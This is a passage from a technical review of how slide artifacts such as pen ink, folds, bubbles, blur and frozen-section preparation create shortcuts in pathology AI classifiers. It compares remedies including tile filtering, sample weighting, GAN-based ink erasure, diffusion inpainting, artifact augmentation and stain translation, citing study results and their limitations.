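Excluding every inked slide eliminates the pen shortcut if the detector finds all the ink. In the invented collection from hospitals A and B, this would discard 150 of the 500 tumour slides but only 10 of the 500 normal ones. The remaining tumours could also be unrepresentative. Pathologists often mark slides for genetic testing, so the unmarked slides may come from smaller or earlier cancers.

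Dropping single tiles wastes less tissue. Parreño Centeno and colleagues compared tile-dropping rules on the 244 CAMELYON16 slides. They cut each slide into all its possible tiles, including those on bare glass, and trained CLAM on 4,000 tiles per slide. They replaced each rejected tile with the next acceptable one in a fixed random order.

Without a rule for rejecting tiles, the AUROC was 0.758. Rejecting tiles that were more than 50% background raised it to 0.839 (95% interval for the gain, 0.034 to 0.132). Limiting artifacts to 20% or 10% of a tile made no clear difference, and the strictest artifact-only rule, a limit of 0.1%, lowered the AUROC by 0.047.

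A rule against background increases the amount of tissue in the bag, while a rule against artifacts reduces it. Suppose a slide has 100,000 tiles, of which 20,000 show tissue. A random 4,000 include about 800 tissue tiles, and with a rule against background all 4,000 show tissue. If a strict artifact rule instead rejects 5,000 of the tissue tiles and none of the glass, tissue makes up 15,000 of the 95,000 acceptable tiles, and the bag contains only about 630 tissue tiles. This is a likely reason for the lower AUROC, though the experiment did not test it.

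Tumour tiles became more common in the same way. Under a combined rule (at most 30% background and 0.1% artifact), they made up 5.6% of the tiles from tumour slides (about 222 per slide), compared with 1.1% (about 45 per slide) under random selection.

Neither result isolates the effect of a shortcut. The background rule would have helped even if no slide had any artifact, because it gives the model more tumour to look at. It also removed many scanner marks, since the artifact detector labels most of them as background, but the experiment did not measure how much of the gain came from that. The AUROC may have fallen under the strict artifact rule because the rule removed useful tissue or because it removed a shortcut, which would have worked on the test slides too, since they came from the same collection as the training slides. Only test slides on which the artifact is no longer associated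 with the diagnosis could separate these explanations.

Most projects should also expect a smaller gain than 0.08, because few of them feed bare glass to a model. CLAM's usual tissue detection scored 0.886 on the same slides, better than any of the new rules, although it drew on a different pool of tiles. On the 17 slides where it disagreed with the combined rule in all three training runs, CLAM's detection was right on 14 and the combined rule on 2.

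Parreño Centeno and colleagues also tested artifact filtering on 112 regions from frozen TCGA lung slides, half of them normal and half squamous cell carcinoma. Each tile had the label of its region. To compare the rules fairly, they trained every classifier on 18,183 tiles, with the same number from each patient and class.

| Artifact allowed in a tile | Tiles available before matching | Accuracy after matching |
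|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 45,211 | 0.880 |
| Up to 5% | 35,276 | 0.892 |
| Up to 1% | 31,880 | 0.892 |
| None | 25,748 | 0.874 |

The strictest rule removed 43% of the tiles and did not improve accuracy. The differences in accuracy between rules are small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.038 for the strictest rule), and the test tiles came from only ten patients. The classifiers performed most evenly across classes under the strictest rule, recognising 88% of normal tiles and 87% of cancer tiles. Under the other rules, their recognition rate was 9 to 13 percentage points higher for cancer tiles than for normal ones.

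The main test set contained only tiles without detected artifact, so this experiment can't show whether the classifiers had learned to use folds or other artifacts as a shortcut. The matching also hides the main drawback of strict filtering, which is that a real project would have fewer tiles to train on. The artifact detector was trained on paraffin slides, so it may have wrongly flagged freezing damage as artifact and rejected more tiles than it would in a paraffin archive.

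### Balancing the artifacts

Balancing keeps the artifacts but makes them equally common in each class. For hospitals A and B, this means choosing equal numbers of tumour and normal slides from each hospital, with the same number inked in each class. Hospital A can supply 100 slides of each class, with 5 inked in each. Hospital B can supply 95 of each, also with 5 inked in each. The balanced set has 390 slides, so 610 of the 1,000 go unused.

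Weighting uses all the slides. Each slide's error counts in training with the weight

w = P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group)

where a group is a combination of hospital and ink, and each P is a share of the whole collection. For an inked normal slide from Hospital A, this is 0.5 × 0.145 / 0.005 = 14.5, and for an inked tumour slide from the same hospital it is 0.5 × 0.145 / 0.140, or about 0.52. Both classes then have the same total weight in every group, so neither ink nor hospital predicts the diagnosis. But five normal slides now count as much as 72 ordinary ones, and the model may memorise them.

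When a group contains only one class, the weighting formula divides by zero. This happens when TCGA slides are grouped into frozen and paraffin, because there are no normal paraffin slides. Weighting can't make up for missing slides. Balancing also corrects only for artifacts that someone has measured. A simple check is to train a classifier on the artifact measurements alone, with the same weights, and confirm that it can't predict the diagnosis in new patients.

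### Erasing ink with CycleGAN

Erasing ink digitally avoids discarding slides or cleaning the glass. Ink beside the tissue is easy to handle. On five of the eight prostate slides that Ali and colleagues used, most of the ink was on empty glass, and they replaced the inked background tiles with plain white ones. A multiple-instance model can leave such tiles out instead. Even small marks are worth removing, because some are written diagnoses. Ali and colleagues mention slides marked "EPE", for extraprostatic extension, meaning that a cancer has grown beyond the prostate.

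Ink across tissue is harder, because there is usually no scan of the same spot without ink to learn from. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, can learn from unrelated sets of inked and clean tiles. One network, G, turns an inked tile x into a clean one, and another, F, adds ink to a clean tile y. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell real tiles from generated ones, which pushes G and F to produce realistic images. The method trains all of them together, and G and F minimise

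L = L_G + L_F + λ (|F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|)

L_G and L_F are penalties for output that the discriminators classify as generated, the vertical bars stand for the average difference between pixels, and λ is a fixed weight. The bracketed terms penalise a round trip that does not return to the original tile, which stops G from replacing the tissue with an unrelated realistic tile.

Venkatesh and colleagues trained such a model on 250,000 tiles of melanoma tissue, half of them inked, and tested it on five slides. A quality-control specialist looked at 50 repaired and 50 clean tiles without knowing which was which and evidently couldn't tell them apart, judging 35 of the repaired tiles clean and 20 of the clean tiles repaired. A separate network classified about 97% of repaired tiles as clean. It was trained only on inked and clean tiles, so this result shows that the ink is gone but does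 not show that the repair is undetectable.

Nuclei-counting software found between 54,197 and 94,668 more nuclei per slide after the repair. No scan of the cleaned glass was available to confirm that these nuclei exist. They probably do under translucent ink, because the outlines in the tiles before and after repair matched closely (average correlation 0.93). For opaque ink the correlation was only 0.61, and Venkatesh and colleagues saw the network fill such areas with random texture. Any nuclei it generates there are invented, and since the ink usually follows the tumour border, they would appear where immune cells matter most.

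CycleGAN can also change tissue that the ink did not hide. *Virtual Histology with Photon Absorption Remote Sensing* (2023) attributes the structures invented in unpaired training to target images in which some features are too common or too rare. In a marked archive, if most inked tiles show tumour and most clean tiles come from normal slides, training pushes the generator to make tumour look normal. The clean tiles should therefore come from ink-free areas of the same marked slides.

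Ali and colleagues also saw unrealistic results from plain CycleGAN and restricted it to inked areas. A small network finds inked tiles, a detector locates the ink within them, and one of two CycleGANs, for dense or sparse tissue, repairs that area. They measured the repair by structural similarity, which compares the patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Structural similarity rose by between 0 and 0.18 on five tiles with simulated ink, and some other repaired tiles showed added texture.

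### Pix2Pix and pairs of images

Pix2Pix needs pairs of images that show the same tissue with and without ink. It has one generator and one discriminator, and the generator minimises

L = L_G + λ |G(x) − y|

where y is now the clean version of the same tile x. The direct comparison with the right answer leaves much less room for invention than a round trip does. *Image-to-image translation for automatic ink removal in whole slide images* (2020) used this method and reported a structural similarity 20% higher than that of earlier methods.

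Ramanathan and colleagues avoided the work of collecting pairs by drawing ink on clean tiles. They took the shape of a stroke from a public set of handwritten letters and digits, filled it with one of seven pen colours and blended it with the tissue. Inside a stroke, each pixel becomes

(1 − α) × tissue + α × ink

with an opacity α between 0.5 and 1. They trained the eraser on 85,715 such pairs, and a separate filter to decide which tiles need erasing. For the test, they scanned 45 breast cancer slides, wiped off the pen and scanned them again.

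The filter missed 863 of 28,375 inked tiles and flagged 47 of 43,437 clean ones. Erasing the ink raised the structural similarity between inked tiles and their cleaned counterparts from 0.05 to 0.47. Clean tiles scored only 0.59 in the same comparison because the two scans had different resolutions, so 0.59 is roughly the best possible score, and erasing closed most of the gap. It did worst on dark ink, where it produced artificial texture and sometimes gave nuclei the wrong colour. At an opacity of 1, the training tiles show none of the tissue under the stroke, so the network can only learn to invent it.

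A mixed rule limits this risk by erasing light ink and dropping tiles with heavy ink. *Fully Automatic Content-Aware Tiling Pipeline for Pathology Whole Slide Images* (2024) describes a pipeline that scores each tile for red, green, blue and dark pen, excludes tiles that score above a cutoff such as 0.9, and cleans the others with the method of Ramanathan and colleagues.

### The trace a repair leaves

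Erasing ink can leave the shortcut in place. In the invented collection, 150 of the 160 inked slides show tumour, so a classifier that can recognise the repaired tiles has a cue as reliable as the ink was, and nobody can see it on the slide.

CycleGAN's training objective even encourages such traces. If the same tissue could have either a green or a black stroke across it, G should turn both inked tiles into the same clean tile, but F then has no way to recover the right stroke. The loss is lower if G leaves a faint pattern in the clean tile from which F can reconstruct the stroke. *Artifact Removal in Histopathology Images* (2022) identifies a limitation of CycleGANs for tasks like this, where many different inputs have the same correct output, and adds rough artifact labels to help the network separate artifact from tissue.

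Training a classifier to tell repaired tiles from tiles that never had ink tests whether the repair worked. Both groups should come from the same hospitals and have the same diagnosis, because otherwise the classifier could succeed by recognising tumour. Patients in the test set must not appear in training. The classifier should use the same image encoder as the diagnostic model, since a weaker one could miss a trace that the diagnostic model can use. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the groups apart using this encoder's features. If the AUROC is 0.9, the shortcut has survived in another form.

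If the test finds a trace, one option is to pass every tile, inked or not, through the eraser, so that its general effect on texture appears in both classes. This may do little harm to clean tiles. On 15,000 of them, Ramanathan and colleagues' eraser left structural similarity almost unchanged (0.59 before and 0.61 after). Remnants of ink would still be present only in tiles that once had it, so the test has to be repeated.

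A researcher can also check the effect on the diagnosis directly by drawing ink on clean normal slides, erasing it and rerunning the diagnostic model. If the tumour probability rises, either the eraser has introduced something that resembles cancer or the model is responding to the repair itself.

### Filling in folds and bubbles

Folds and bubbles can cover far more than a single tile. Lee and colleagues found artifacts of at least megapixel size on 63.7% of TCGA breast cancer slides. Their method, RestorePath, removes the damaged area and fills it with a diffusion model. To decide what kind of tissue to generate at a point p, the model uses a weighted average of the embeddings of intact tiles:

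c_p = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, with w_i ≈ 1 / d_i²

Here y_i is the embedding of intact tile i and d_i is its distance from p. The nearest tissue therefore has the most influence.

Lee and colleagues tested three networks on 80 breast images with artificial bubbles. The networks classified 86% to 87% of the original images correctly, 61% to 73% of those with bubbles and 76% to 80% of the repaired ones. Discarding the damaged tiles instead of repairing them gave an accuracy of 64% to 73%. Repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, each image had a single label for the whole field, so filling a damaged area to match its surroundings was likely to produce the right class. If a bubble completely hid a small metastasis, repair would fill the area with normal tissue.

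On lymph-node slides with small metastases, the three models did about as well on the repaired versions as on the originals, and two did slightly better. A repaired image can't contain more evidence about the patient than the original, so this gain is either chance or a sign that the generator draws unusually typical tumour. The comparison with discarding damaged tiles is also unfair on these slides. Lee and colleagues painted those tiles black, which gave the models a kind of input absent from their training data. A multiple-instance model can instead be run without the damaged tiles.

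*Artifact Restoration in Histology Images with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) trains its repair model only on artifact-free images. This removes one way the model could learn a link between artifact and diagnosis, but the repaired images still need the test for traces.

### Pen outlines as training labels

Pen marks can also be useful, because they show where a pathologist saw tumour. *Overcoming an annotation hurdle* (Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues, 2021) turns them into training labels. The software finds black, blue and green strokes on a thumbnail of the slide, thickens them to close small gaps, and fills the enclosed area. It then subtracts the strokes and any empty glass, leaving a map of the outlined tissue.

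On 319 slides, the software had a median Dice score of 0.942 and a mean of 0.865 against outlines that a pathologist had drawn on screen. The mean is lower because the software fails badly on a few slides, mostly those with open or ring-shaped outlines. It processed all the slides in 15 minutes, while the pathologist took about 5 hours.

Labels taken from pen marks, like manual annotations, allow tumour and normal tiles to come from the same slide. But a pathologist who outlines an area for sequencing may leave other tumour outside it, and tiles from that tumour would be mislabelled as normal. Any tile with a remnant of the stroke must also be removed, or the model will learn that ink lies at the border of tumour.

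When labels come from pen marks, errors in detecting the marks become errors in the labels. Ström and colleagues, who labelled prostate biopsies using the pen marks beside them, ignored any dark object narrower than 0.4 millimetres. Otherwise their software would have detected the thin edge of the glass as a pen mark and labelled nearby benign tissue as cancer.

### Training with artifacts added

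A developer can add more artifacts to the training images, at random and regardless of the label, instead of removing them. In the invented collection, ink appears on 30% of tumour slides and 2% of normal slides, an odds ratio of 21. If software draws ink on a random half of all slides, the rates become 65% and 51%, and the odds ratio falls to 1.8. This works only if the model can't distinguish drawn ink from real ink. Adding ink only to normal slides until the rates match would create another shortcut, because nearly all the ink on normal slides would be artificial and all the ink on tumour slides would be real.

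The best recent evidence on this method concerns degradation. Parreño Centeno and colleagues, who ran the insertion test on tumour and stroma, also trained the same model with real artifacts pasted into half of its training tiles. The pasted pieces covered 5% to 35% of a tile. Two control versions had the same kind of disturbance without the artifacts:

| Pasted into training tiles | Dice score with artifacts over 30% of the test tile |
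|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.836 |
| Patches of clean tissue | 0.844 |
| Patches of plain colour with noise (random erasing) | 0.852 |
| Real artifacts | 0.896 |

Training with real artifacts beat both controls in all three training runs, and the score on undisturbed tiles stayed at 0.914. When Parreño Centeno and colleagues froze the foundation model and trained only the small network on top, which holds about 4% of the parameters, the gain was about as large (0.061, compared with 0.059 without freezing). A project can therefore try this remedy without retraining its encoder.

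The test artifacts came from different slides than the training artifacts, but the same software pasted in both. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to cope with pasted edges, and a test on naturally damaged tiles would settle this. The clean-tissue patches also tended to be smaller than the artifacts, which makes that control somewhat weaker. The experiment did not include an artifact associated with one class in training, so it is not evidence that pasting breaks a shortcut. Based on the odds ratio, pasting should do so, and an insertion test with separate counts for each class would show whether it does.

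### Making frozen sections look like paraffin

Freezing changes the whole slide, so pasting can't imitate it. Several groups instead translate frozen images into the paraffin style. Gadermayr and colleagues did this for thyroid tumours with a generator that translates from frozen to paraffin but not back. It is trained to keep the content of each spot in the frozen image at the same spot in the translated one. In every configuration, classifiers were more accurate on translated frozen sections than on untranslated ones, though they were usually more accurate still on real paraffin sections. Each test set had only about eight slides per preparation, and Gadermayr and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from evening out the colours.

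Newer translators produce images closer to real paraffin sections, at least by the usual measure, Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* (2026), the model MUPAD reached an FID of 324 on lung tissue, against 435 for AI-FFPE, an earlier translator made for this task, and 509 for CycleGAN. On brain tissue the figures were 589, 731 and 968. *Leveraging Pre-trained Models for FF-to-FFPE Histopathological Image Translation* (2024) also reports better results than earlier methods on TCGA lung slides.

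A low FID means that the translated images look like paraffin sections as a group, but it does not show that a particular tumour survived the translation. *Enhancing frozen histological section images using permanent-section-guided deep learning with nuclei attention* (2024) notes that most datasets have no paraffin section of the same spot to compare with. It also warns that frozen sections often have blank areas, and that filling them with artificial tissue could mislead pathologists. According to *F2FLDM* (2024), translation can also leave freezing artifacts in place and introduce new ones.

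Translation is a poor remedy for the TCGA shortcut in particular. If a developer translated the frozen normal slides and combined them with real paraffin tumours, every normal image would be generated and every tumour image real, so any trace of the generator would separate the classes perfectly. If the collection has enough frozen tumours, it is safer to train on frozen slides alone and use translation, if at all, on both classes.

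### Foundation models trained to ignore the hospital

Foundation models encode the hospital in the embedding of almost every tile, so correcting the model itself could save work in every later project. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) retrained ten of these models to respond less to scanner and staining. Their average robustness index, which is higher when tiles with similar embeddings share a tissue type and not just a hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. For UNI2-h, a successor of UNI, it rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Performance on most diagnostic and molecular tasks also improved slightly.

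The change is easiest to see in the weaker models. Before retraining, one of them, Phikon-v2, clustered lymph-node tiles by hospital, with no relation to metastasis. After retraining, the clusters followed metastasis and hardly reflected the hospital, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the retraining.

None of these tests used pen marks, folds, bubbles or blur. The index combines all differences between hospitals, including their laboratory methods, so differences in section thickness may have contributed, but nobody measured them separately. Filiot and colleagues caution that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic model holds up at a new hospital, and the two datasets they used to study the mechanism vary only the scanner, or the scanner and the stain. A model unaffected by the scanner could still respond strongly to ink, so a retrained encoder needs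 the same insertion tests as any other.

### Matching the remedy to the artifact

The table assumes that the artifact counts and the tests on the unchanged model have already identified the problem.

| Artifact and situation | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pen on glass beside the tissue | Drop the tiles | Ink drawn on the glass of normal slides no longer changes the tumour probability |
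| Translucent pen across tissue, mostly on tumour slides | Draw ink on random training slides of both classes, or erase it | Inked normal slides cause no extra false alarms; after erasing, a classifier can't spot repaired tiles |
| Opaque pen over tumour | Drop the tiles; clean and rescan if little tumour remains | Every tumour slide still has tumour tiles |
| Folds or bubbles on a few tiles, equally common in both classes | Paste real artifacts into training tiles; drop only unreadable ones | Fewer missed tumours on naturally damaged slides |
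| Blur | Rescan affected slides of both classes and all hospitals; otherwise add realistic blur in training | Small and low-grade tumours remain detectable as blur increases |
| Artifacts that follow the hospital | Balance or weight classes within each hospital | The score holds at a hospital left out of training |
| Paraffin tumours and frozen normal tissue | Use one preparation for both classes | AUROC is well above 0.5 within that preparation |
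| Different section thickness in each class | Re-cut some blocks of both classes at the same thickness | Scores for the same block agree across thicknesses |
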